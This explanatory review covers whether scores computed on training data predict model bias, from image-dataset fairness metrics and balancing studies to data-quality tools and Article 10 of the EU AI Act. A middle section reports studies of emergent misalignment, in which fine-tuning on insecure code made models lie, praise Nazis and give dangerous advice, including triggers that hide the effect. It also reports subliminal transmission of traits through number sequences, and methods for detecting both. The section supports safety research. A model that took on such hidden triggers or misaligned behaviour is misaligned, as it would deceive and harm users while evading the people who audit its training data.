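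This is strong evidence that a simple count can predict what a model learns. However, the count predicts which words will have the strongest associations, not necessarily how strong those associations will be. Suppose women appear in 40, 50 and 60 percent of the training pictures for three words, and the model draws women 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time. A straight line fits these numbers perfectly, although the model has tripled the imbalance for the first and third words. The results for race were inconclusive, because too few captions combined the words with people who weren't white.

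Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. The models had 55 different architectures and had learned from 26 datasets. Each took 26 association tests, one of which, for example, measures whether pictures of young people lie closer to pleasant words than pictures of old people do. The score is

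d = (average for the first group − average for the second group) / standard deviation

where the value for each picture or word is its similarity to pleasant things minus its similarity to unpleasant ones. The researchers treat a d of 0.2 or more as significant.

The choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of d. The study estimated how much higher d was for each family of datasets than for CC12M, a collection whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word. The difference was 0.31 to 0.40 for most families and largest, at 0.61, for DFN, whose makers used a neural network to select good pairs of pictures and captions. Architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. The study didn't calculate what share of the bias the training data explains.

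Filtering for quality was associated with more bias. Ghate and colleagues think this is probably because the people who design the filters don't consider whether the data represents groups fairly. But they define bias very broadly. Eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, and a high score on these means only that the model has learned which things people find pleasant. Models that did better on ordinary image tasks scored higher on these tests, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. The correlations for race and age were mostly not significant, and two of those for gender were negative. The estimates for the datasets pool all 26 tests, so filtering may have raised d partly by producing more capable models.

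The study also identifies each dataset only by its family. It shows that the choice of data matters, but not that a score calculated from the data would have predicted the bias.

### Biased models from balanced data

Research in the late 2010s suggested that a dataset with a perfect score can still produce an unfair model. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) reported that models trained on two image collections, COCO and imSitu, exaggerated the associations between gender and particular objects or activities, and exaggerated the strongest ones most. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) tested whether selecting training images so that men and women appear equally often with each object or activity would fix this. The models still amplified gender bias as much as before. The paper suggested that this happens because the images contain many unlabeled features that correlate with gender, which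 nobody can balance directly.

*Does Data Repair Lead to Fair Models?* (2021) disputes that result. It uses a similar set-up on COCO but selects the images differently, and reports less amplification and better accuracy than the earlier balancing method did. The balancing method evidently matters, but a model with less amplification can still be unfair.

#### Features that stand in for the group

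Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) investigated when balancing works in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. One way to balance a dataset is to weight each record:

weight = P(label) × P(group) / P(label and group)

In the table of 100 women and 100 men that illustrated Cramér's V, 30 women have a positive label. The number would be 45 if sex and label were unrelated, so each of the 30 counts 1.5 times. Each of the 60 men with a positive label counts 0.75 times. Weighting the other records in the same way reduces V to 0.

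To test balancing, the researchers trained models to decide whether a handwritten digit in a picture was smaller or larger than 5. Each picture belonged to one of two groups, indicated by the color of a strip of noise at the top. Group and answer were strongly associated in the unbalanced data but not in the test pictures.

| Training data | Accuracy overall | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
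| Unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, with a second clue in the picture | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, with color that also depends on the digit | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The second clue was a green cross whose position, top left or top right, was associated with the answer. Nobody had balanced the position, so the model could rely on it. In the last row, the color depended on both the group and the digit, so one color appeared with only one answer even after balancing. The model apparently learned this as a rule and failed on every test picture that broke it. V between group and label is 0 in all three balanced datasets, yet accuracy for the worst group ranges from 0 to 83.6 percent.

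Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested balancing on a much larger scale in *CLIP the Bias*. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion captioned pictures. Their algorithm balanced the data by equalizing the numbers of men and women and removing the association between gender and occupation. Models trained on the balanced data were less likely to match unrelated pictures with "man" instead of "woman", and they associated occupations less strongly with gender. But the researchers concluded that balancing isn't enough to make a model behave fairly.

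Other features can again stand in for gender. Even if men and women appear equally often as pilots, a model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, and machinery may appear more often with men in other pictures. The researchers therefore also balanced a list of possible stand-ins, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This further reduced the preference for "man" in unrelated pictures, but the association between gender and occupation was worse than with simple balancing, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

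Balancing also had mixed effects on quality. The models became better at classifying pictures but worse at matching pictures with captions. Better filtering and a newer architecture seemed to make up for this. With both, the share of pictures whose correct caption was among the model's top five choices rose from 86 to 87 percent after balancing.

#### Groups that are harder to learn

A model can also treat groups unequally when no feature gives the label away. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, created two "groups" of images with equal numbers and no association between group and label. In one group, the model had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, which is easy. In the other, it had to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores, which is hard. The model was less accurate on the hard group, as one would expect, but the gap was wider when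 one model learned both groups than when separate models learned one each. The amplification factor compares the two gaps:

amplification factor = gap with one shared model / gap with separate models

For example, if separate models for two groups are 95 and 85 percent accurate and a shared model is 94 and 79 percent accurate on those groups, the gap grows from 10 points to 15, a factor of 1.5. Bell and Sagun found the same effect with real groups. Gaps were wider than expected between racial groups when a model estimated people's ages, and between income levels when a model recognized household objects.

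A tool may not be able to identify the harder group in advance. Bell and Sagun used the distance between classes' average images to predict which pairs of classes a model would confuse, but this explained less than 6 percent of the variation. The distance is a crude measure, and a better one might explain more. However, the difficult pairs also differed between types of model, and a measure of the data alone can't account for that because it gives the same result for every model.

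#### Choices made in training

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification was related to a model's capacity, accuracy and overconfidence, and to the amount of training data. It also changed a great deal during training. Amplification occurred mainly when the model could recognize the group more easily than the class. A score such as V doesn't measure how easy either is to recognize.

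The type of model can matter too. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared seven models on four collections of facial expressions. CLIP and ViT, which are transformers, were the most biased, and ResNet and XceptionNet, which use an older design called a convolutional network, were the least. Ghate and colleagues found that architecture has no significant effect, but only 17 of their 131 models used a convolutional network to process images, so their study was poorly suited to detecting such a difference.

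Even the order of the training data can affect a model's bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained some models on balanced data for the first 10 percent of training and on the original data for the rest. They trained others on the original data first and on balanced data for the last 10 percent. Both groups trained on the same mixture, so any score for the whole dataset would be the same. Yet the models' preference for "man" or "woman" in unrelated pictures depended heavily on which data came last. The association between gender and occupation depended instead on how long the model trained on balanced data, regardless of when.

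### Early warnings or audits of the finished model

Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) argue in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* that dataset scores are useful early warnings of unfairness in trained models. They used five tabular datasets, including COMPAS and the German loan records, and four common learning algorithms. In 1,600 rounds of training, they compared the gap between two groups' rates of favorable labels with the same gap in the model's predictions. When they used samples small enough to differ noticeably from one another, the two gaps mostly rose and fell together. They conclude that checking the data takes little computation and can reveal a biased collection process, or a change in incoming data, before anyone trains a model.

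The correlation weakened as the training samples grew. Shome and colleagues infer that a model with enough data can overcome some of the bias. A simpler possible explanation is that large samples from the same table overlap heavily, so their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with unfairness in the trained models. The correlation also disappeared when the researchers changed the number of columns, because their dataset scores use only the group and the label. A developer who adds a column that stands in for race would see no change in such a score.

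Their paper also states that a model trained on unbiased data cannot be biased against a group. The experiments with balanced data contradict this, at least if "unbiased" means a perfect score for the known groups and labels.

Bell and Sagun argue that checking a dataset can't replace auditing the trained model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) agree that prediction is currently poor. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, they imagine a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as US labor statistics report. Giving women the same share of the training pictures is not enough, and they write that no current training method achieves the goal. For language models, each further stage of training could strengthen or weaken a bias. They still want researchers to go beyond auditing finished models and develop theories that predict bias from the training process,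 much as developers can already predict a model's average error from its size and the amount of computing used to train it.

The evidence supports using dataset scores as early warnings of unfairness mainly when they show a strong association between a group and a label. Such associations predicted unfairness moderately well in the AffectNet experiments, and they accounted for more than half of the variation in gender bias between words in the models trained on LAION-400M and similar data. A bad score is therefore a sound reason to investigate or repair a dataset before spending money on training. The case for testing the trained model is strongest when the dataset scores well, since a model trained on balanced data got every picture in one group wrong.

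## Harmless-looking text that changes how language models behave

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so every token acts as a label. The data has no equivalent of a table in which 100 women and 100 men each have a positive or negative label. A web page has no column for its author's sex or age, and it may mention many people or none. Even when a text mentions a group, the mention alone isn't enough to tell what a model will learn about that group. For example, "Women can't be engineers" and "Who still believes that women can't be engineers?" contain the same phrase but make opposite points.

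### Counting phrases in a corpus

Tools for large collections of text mostly count and search. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes WIMBD, software that counts documents, tokens, languages and source websites, and looks for duplicates, toxic language and personal information. It also counts how often demographic terms occur with positive or negative sentiment, which is its closest equivalent to a test for stereotypical bias. Its search function can find benchmark questions that have leaked into the training text.

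*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts how often a run of consecutive tokens (an n-gram) of any length appears in a corpus of a trillion tokens. These counts are enough to build a simple language model. If "the nurse said that" occurs 1,000 times and "she" comes next 700 times, the model gives "she" a probability of 70 percent, which a user can compare with the figure for "the doctor said that". The paper found that these predictions can improve those of existing neural language models, so exact counts help predict how text continues.

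But the user has to think of the phrase to search for and then interpret the matches. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) reviewed the open tools as of March 2024 in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* and found that they did little more than search for n-grams, show random samples and report overall statistics. They suggest that tools should also show the documents in which a phrase occurs. Without that context, a user can't distinguish the two sentences about engineers by looking at a count.

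*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with 14 diagnostics for datasets and for the programs that score a model's answers. The diagnostics include measures of representativeness and stereotypes, and none requires running a language model. The user specifies the protected attributes and a reference distribution, and the software checks that the dataset contains what each diagnostic needs before running it. The library is for auditing benchmarks, the sets of test questions that measure a model's bias, and not the text a model learns from. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that each diagnostic reproduces answers worked out by hand, but they report no audit of a real dataset.

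All these tools check for something visible in the text. Since 2025, experiments have shown that fine-tuning a model on text can change its behavior in ways that have no visible connection to the text's subject.

### Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user requested Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without being asked to and without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when the questions had nothing to do with code. Models changed in this way answered 47.4 percent of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, which was a lower score than before. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent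 misalignment.

Other researchers have reproduced it many times. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the same code to fine-tune four models, including GPT-4.1 and the much newer Qwen3.5, and asked each one eight open-ended questions 30 times. Alignment scores fell in all four. Fine-tuning on subjects other than code can also cause it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after narrow fine-tuning on medicine, finance or sports. Each gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its training subject, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the answers were misaligned.

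A security scanner could find the flawed code and a doctor could recognize the bad medical advice, but it is much harder to predict how far the damage will spread. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 harmful datasets by combining three subjects with four tasks: advice, tutoring, critique and summarization. Misalignment spread more to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring is therefore likely to be more misaligned when tutoring in finance than when summarizing medical text. In experiments with an artificial language, misalignment also spread further from tasks that the model had already learned well, so the same kind of harmful data can have different effects depending on the model's earlier training.

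The amount of harmful data in a dataset is also a poor guide to how a model trained on it will behave. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the flawed code with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The misalignment reappeared when the researchers instructed the model to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the training data. With that instruction, 22.3 percent of answers were misaligned when 20 percent of the data was flawed code, and 25 percent were misaligned when 90 percent of the data was flawed code. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 31.2 and 43.3 percent.

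The trigger can be an ordinary topic. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user felt bored on a fishing trip. Someone who tested only the road trip question would have wrongly concluded that the harmless recipes had prevented the problem.

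The apparent purpose of the data also matters. Betley and colleagues made another dataset in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and found no emergent misalignment after training on it. Dubiński and colleagues later found some in GPT-4.1 when the questions it was asked mentioned an educational purpose. A scanner would report security flaws in both datasets but not the difference in their effects.

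### Number sequences that transmit a preference

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader can at least find something wrong with the data. Also in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where there is nothing to find, which they called subliminal learning. The experiment has four steps:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes every reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
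3. A "student", which is a copy of the original model without the instruction, trains on these numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student names the teacher's animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. They also transmitted misalignment through numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

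In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 number sequences per dataset and asking the model 50 questions 100 times each. Before training, the model named a wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model instructed to love wolves, it named one in up to 50.4 percent when the researchers used Qwen's default standing instruction, a short text placed before every conversation, in both training and testing.

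In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the effect relies on meaningful associations, such as a hidden code that uses extra nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened an effect that relied on such associations, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They infer that accidental connections inside the model play a key role, though they ran only one version of this test.

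A tiny invented model shows how accidental connections can transmit a trait. It has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its answer to a number question is a + b, and its fondness for owls is b. Setting b to 1 creates a teacher, whose answer to the number question is therefore 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 is then trained to give the same answer. Training raises both weights equally, because both contribute equally to the answer, and stops when each reaches 0.5. The student is then half as fond of owls as the teacher, although it never saw a question about owls. If the student's number answers had depended on a and a third weight, c, rather than on a and b, b would have stayed at 0.

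Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a student that shares the teacher's starting weights, and a loss based on squared errors, it follows from an approximation in Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*:

student's first step · teacher's change ≈ average of (teacher's output − original output)²

The dot means multiplying the two lists of weight changes item by item and adding the results. In the example, the step is (1, 1) and the teacher's change is (0, 1), so both sides equal 1. A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about.

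A misaligned teacher model can pass on its misalignment without writing the training text. Askin and colleagues had students generate their own responses to harmless prompts, while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token. Misalignment still passed to the students, and more strongly than when they trained on text the teacher had written. A tool that inspected this training text would be checking text the students wrote themselves.

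### Predicting the change from internal representations

If the text shows nothing, the model's internal reaction to it might. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a way to predict the effect of a dataset without training. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. The method uses these lists as follows:

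1. Run the training examples through the untrained model, and record each layer's list for the last token of each example.
2. Average the lists for each layer.
3. Ask the untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and add the averages to its internal representations as it answers:

new representation = question's representation + α × average for the dataset

4. Repeat this many times and count how often the answers show the trait.

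The scaling factor α sets how strongly the data influences the answer. For example, suppose each list has only two numbers, and three training examples give (2, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 2). Their average is (2, 2). If the question's representation is (1, 5) and α is 0.5, the new representation is (1, 5) + 0.5 × (2, 2) = (2, 6).

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets that appear unrelated to the preferences they transmit. The panda dataset contains number sequences, and the other three contain ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen3-14B named each favorite.

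| Favorite | Untrained | Predicted | After training on the biased data | After training on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 13.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 9.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

(Where the rate changed by less than a threshold, the paper lists the untrained figure. It doesn't give the threshold, which varied between models and tasks.)

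Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o predicted anything for any of the four datasets, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs to look for. The new method correctly predicted a rise in three cases. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for training and testing the model.

The method was much less accurate at predicting the size of the changes. All four predicted rises were between 7 and 13 points, while the real changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. The method predicted about equal risk for the panda and Reagan datasets, but one had more than five times the effect of the other. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, it predicted a panda rate of 23.2 percent, but the rate after training was 63.4 percent.

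Training on ordinary data reduced New York's rate even further than training on the biased data, so the fall seems to come mostly from fine-tuning itself. Adding the dataset's average to the representations doesn't simulate the other effects of fine-tuning. Wang, Xu and colleagues leave this anomaly for future work.

#### Choosing the scaling factor

The predictions also depend heavily on α. With 32 examples from the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 9.4 percent at α = 0, 18.8 percent at 1, 21.4 percent at 2 and 3.2 percent at 3, where the model's answers began to turn into repetitive nonsense. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the one with the best result. In an appendix, they describe this as the largest value at which the model still writes coherently while showing as much of the trait as possible. A user could apply that rule without knowing the right answer,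 but it favors predictions of an increase and would tend to miss a decrease like New York's.

The safety tests are harder to interpret. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75 percent of hostile prompts. Training on 100 harmless instructions with no safety content raised this to 44.85 percent, and the method predicted 52.1. Training on 100 harmless instructions that did discuss safety raised it to 41.85 percent, and the method predicted 47.25. But with the second set, subtracting twice the average instead of adding it gave 48 percent. At least part of the predicted risk may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the data contains. Training on the flawed-code dataset raised the unsafe rate to 45.4 percent, but training on secure code raised it to 47.85, so this test showed no sign of emergent misalignment.

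Another limitation is that each biased dataset contained only biased examples. If one example in ten is biased, the biased examples contribute only a tenth of the average. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures would be harder. Mixing in ordinary examples wouldn't necessarily make the data safe, because the models trained on mostly harmless recipes still misbehaved when a question mentioned fishing.

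### Scoring data with persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal representations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers usually find such directions by subtraction:

vector = average representation with the trait − average representation without it

Adding a persona vector while a model answers strengthens the trait that the vector represents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, for four traits, vectors from early in a model's training still work on the finished model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. This suggests that a developer could compute a vector once and use it for later versions of the same model.

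The developer could also use the vector to check a dataset by running the data through the untrained model, averaging the representations, and measuring how far the average lies along the vector. Unlike the method of Wang, Xu and colleagues, this needs no generated answers and no scaling factor. But both methods require the developer to name the trait in advance, either to build the vector or to write the test question. Both also assume that the untrained model's representations of the data contain some trace of the trait.

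Hadley and Gultepe's results cast doubt on that assumption. They built vectors for 55 animals by a similar subtraction and compared the untrained model's average representations of 512 subliminal number lists with those of 512 ordinary ones. The difference between the two averages did not correlate with the right animal's vector, and adding it to the model produced no coherent preference.

Hadley and Gultepe had more success with gradients, which measure how training on the data would push the representations. When they had created the teacher by adding a vector, the gradients pointed partly toward the right animal in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. They found no such link in either model when they had given the teacher an instruction instead. They add that they would probably not have recognized the animal without already having its vector.

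Wang, Xu and colleagues do report a trace in the representations. When they translated the representations into token probabilities, "New York City" was more probable toward the end of the biased examples than at the same point in ordinary ones. Those examples were written text, which leaves more room for faint associations than lists of numbers do. But the panda data had only numbers, and the prediction for it was fairly good. The two teams used different models and averages, and nobody seems to have run both tests on the same data.

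### Recovering the hidden instruction

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe SALVE, a method that searches for the instruction that makes the data least surprising to the untrained model, so nobody has to guess the trait. Suppose a teacher with a secret instruction writes a 7 at a given point 60 percent of the time, and the model without that instruction would write one 50 percent of the time. Surprise is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what was written. It is 0.673 if the model gives a 7 a probability of 60 percent, and 0.693 if it gives 50 percent. This small difference adds up over thousands of numbers, and in theory no other instruction fits the data better than the teacher's own.

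SALVE can't search every possible instruction, so it first adjusts a list of numbers that stands in for an instruction until the list fits the data well. It then uses the same model to put that list into words, and builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit the data.

SALVE made five attempts on number sequences for each of four animals, and 18 of the 20 instructions it recovered named the right animal. One began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Seven other search methods, including one in which a language model read examples and proposed instructions, never produced an instruction that named the animal. SALVE also worked on real data. Hu and colleagues used an existing technique to select 25,000 pairs of responses from a larger public collection so that training on them would encourage sycophancy or misalignment. For almost all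 of the five models tested, at least one of three attempts recovered an instruction that clearly reflected the trait, while randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic instructions.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a check before training can expose a hidden trait. But Hu and colleagues tested only deliberately constructed datasets, and they warn that a single instruction may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. The recovered instructions can also contain invented details, such as one for sycophancy that also mentioned being judgmental about carbohydrates.

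SALVE can also identify traits that the student never acquires, which limits its use as a forecast. Two Llama models barely changed after ordinary training on the animal data, yet SALVE usually recovered the animal from that data. The models did pick up the preference when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the student's standing instruction, or trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers.

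#### Other signals before and after training

Madl tried to predict how much of a trait a student will acquire. His score, coverage, is the cosine of the angle between the student's first training step and the change that created the teacher. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-weight example, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In a small network for recognizing digits, the rank correlation between coverage and the amount of transfer was about 0.95.

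It didn't carry over to language models. Madl removed a company's name from everything the student learned to predict, but the student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because neighboring tokens had carried the preference. He also transmitted sycophancy, and none of the four audits he tried detected it. He concludes that no method of screening data before training has been validated for any naturally occurring case he tested. Calculating coverage also requires the teacher's weights, which people who download a dataset rarely have.

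After a trial training run, one can search the model's weights for an unknown trait. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) train copies of a model on several different datasets from one teacher. They look for a change that is nearly the same in every copy, since skills should vary with the task but the teacher's trait should not. Suppose three copies change by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one direction and by 1, 5 and 9 in another. The second change is larger on average, but dividing each average by the variance of the three values gives 150 for the first and 0.47 for the second. When the trait was a hidden preference for an animal, amplifying the consistent direction made the model mention that animal in unrelated answers, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method requires several rounds of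 training, which a check on the data is supposed to avoid.

### One dataset, many outcomes

Nief and colleagues' results for wolves show why a score for the data alone can't predict the outcome. In every row of the table, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on numbers written by a teacher model instructed to love wolves. The rows differ only in the standing instruction and the size of the adapter, a small set of added weights that developers often train instead of the whole model.

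| Standing instruction in training | Standing instruction in the test | Adapter size (rank) | Answers naming a wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | Same | 2 | 1.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | Same | 32 | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | Same | 512 | 10.3% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 32 | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Same | 8 | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 8 | 0.9% |

The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of an adapter. They call subliminal learning a fragile artifact. If so, accidents are less of a concern, but an attacker could still look for settings that work. The effect may be less fragile in other models. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many number sequences and different training settings, and got the same model to name the target animal almost every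 time.

Some hidden effects do spread to unrelated models. Hu and colleagues used one small model to select response pairs for sycophancy and misalignment, and the pairs changed the behavior of four unrelated models too. A problem found with one model can therefore be a reason for caution when training another. Finding no problem is much weaker evidence that the data is safe for another model, because that model may have the connections that the first one lacks.

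A score calculated from the text alone would be the same for all six rows of the wolf table, although the results range from 0.9 to 97.9 percent. In the formula for information quality, U(X, f | g), the data X and the goal g stay the same across these rows, while f, the model and how it is trained, changes. Image datasets showed a milder version of this problem, since balanced data could still produce an unfair model. With subliminal learning, even a perfect description of X doesn't establish whether the dataset is fit for use. A developer who wants to know has to test it together with the model and training settings they plan to use.

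## From scores to a decision to use the data

Scores alone aren't enough to decide whether to train a model on a dataset. A tool may report that women make up 40 percent of the records, but that result can pass or fail only if somebody has set a minimum. Even then, a pass justifies using the data only if the checks cover what could go wrong. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps for audits of whether AI systems keep working when conditions change. A metric is a measurement, such as accuracy on blurred pictures. An acceptance criterion is the value the measurement has to reach. The audit is a judgment about whether the evidence supports a specific claim, and within what limits. Deciding whether to use a dataset requires the same three steps.

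### IBM's Data Quality for AI toolkit

IBM's Data Quality for AI toolkit mainly supplies metrics. *Data Quality Toolkit* (Gupta, Patel and colleagues, 2021) describes ten of them for tabular data. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the software found no problem.

| Metric | What lowers the score |
|---|---|
| Class overlap | Similar records with different labels |
| Label purity | Labels that look wrong |
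| Class parity | Labels that are much rarer than others |
| Feature relevance | Columns that don't help predict the label |
| Data homogeneity | Mixed formats, such as several ways of writing a date |
| Data fairness | Different rates of the favorable label in different groups |
| Correlation detection | Numerical columns that closely track one another |
| Data completeness | Missing values |
| Outlier detection | Records far from the rest |
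| Data duplicates | Repeated records |

Each score comes with an explanation and a suggested repair, which the software can carry out. For some repairs, such as changing a label, the user can approve each change first. The toolkit also produces a Data Readiness Report, which shows the next user the data's original scores and all later changes.

The fairness score uses disparate impact, which is one group's rate of favorable labels divided by the other group's rate. If 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men have the favorable label, the score is 0.5. The user needs a criterion to decide whether that score is acceptable. In 1978, for example, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

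Setting a criterion for label purity is harder. Gupta and colleagues changed 10 percent of the labels at random in 41 datasets and trained models on the altered data. Performance fell by more than 1 percent on 25 of the datasets, and by 11 percent on the worst affected. The same amount of error can therefore be nearly harmless in one dataset and serious in another, so no single minimum score would suit both.

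Even a dataset with perfect scores can be unfit for use. The duplicates metric uses a standard function that finds only exact copies, so it would miss a person entered twice with different spellings of their name. None of the ten metrics compares the data with a reference population, so a dataset could score 1 on all ten and still be unrepresentative.

### How weights change the ranking

People who have to choose between datasets often combine several scores into one. The usual method is a weighted average:

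overall score = w₁ × representativeness + w₂ × bias + w₃ × correctness

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Here are two invented datasets that a bank might use to train a model for approving loans. A higher score is better in every row, including the bias row.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness (1 − total variation distance) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Bias (disparate impact) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
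| Correctness (share of labels that are right) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Overall, with equal weights | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Overall, with 60% of the weight on bias and 20% on each of the others | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Dataset A has the higher overall score when the three properties are weighted equally. If the weight on bias rises above 37 percent and the other two properties share the rest equally, dataset B scores higher. That threshold is only slightly above the one-third that bias gets under equal weights, and it would be hard to justify choosing 33 percent over 38 percent.

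The choice of bias formula can also change which dataset scores higher, even when the data and the weights stay the same. Suppose that the favorable label goes to 30 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other in dataset A, and to 45 and 50 percent in dataset B. These rates give the ratios in the table. If the two groups are the same size, Cramér's V is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B, so a bias score of 1 − V would be 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B. With these scores, A stays ahead until bias has more than half of the weight. At a weight of 45 percent, A therefore scores higher with 1 − V, but B scores higher with the ratio.

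DataPilot, a research tool from Georgia Tech and Adobe (Narechania, Du and colleagues, 2023), helps people choose columns from a large, unfamiliar table. It scores each column from 0 to 100 on completeness, correctness and "objectivity", which is how closely the column's values match a target distribution, such as equal numbers of men and women. The overall score is the plain average of the three unless the user sets other weights. DataPilot marks a column green if its overall score is at least 90, yellow if it is at least 67 but below 90, and red if it is lower.

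A column that scores 100, 100 and 70 averages 90, so it is green despite its skew. In their user study, Narechania and colleagues chose the cutoffs to produce a reasonable mix of colors, so that participants would be neither demoralized nor overconfident. This makes sense for an experiment, but green then marks the better columns in that file, which may not be good enough for a given task.

### The case for and against a single score

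A single score lets people sort hundreds of datasets or columns, and it helps those who don't work with data themselves. One data engineer whom Narechania and colleagues interviewed wanted something like LinkedIn's measure of profile completeness, so that managers could see how good their data was and enforce their policies on it. Another argument for a single score is that a person who looks at ten separate scores still has to weigh them against one another, usually without telling anyone how. If the weights are written down, other people can at least challenge them.

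The main objection to an average is that high scores can hide a low one. A dataset that scores 1 on representativeness, 1 on bias and 0.4 on correctness has an average of 0.8, the same as dataset B, although 60 percent of its labels are wrong. The scores also aren't in the same units. A completeness score of 0.9 may mean that a tenth of the cells are empty, while a disparate impact of 0.9 means that one group gets the favorable label nine-tenths as often as the other. There is no reason to think these are equally bad. Finally, the gap between 0.82 and 0.80 could be smaller than the measurement error, which few tools report.

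A better procedure is to set a minimum score for each property, based on the task, and reject any dataset that falls below even one of them. If the minimum is 0.75 for all three properties, the bank should reject both datasets, but it couldn't tell that from either average. Weights are still useful for ranking the datasets that pass, especially if the report shows how much the weights can change before the ranking changes.

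### The legal test in Article 10

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. "As far as possible" applies only to errors and missing data. The data must meet all of these requirements, so a company can't make up for unrepresentative data with error-free records, as it could if the scores were averaged. Several datasets can meet the requirements in combination even if none of them would alone.

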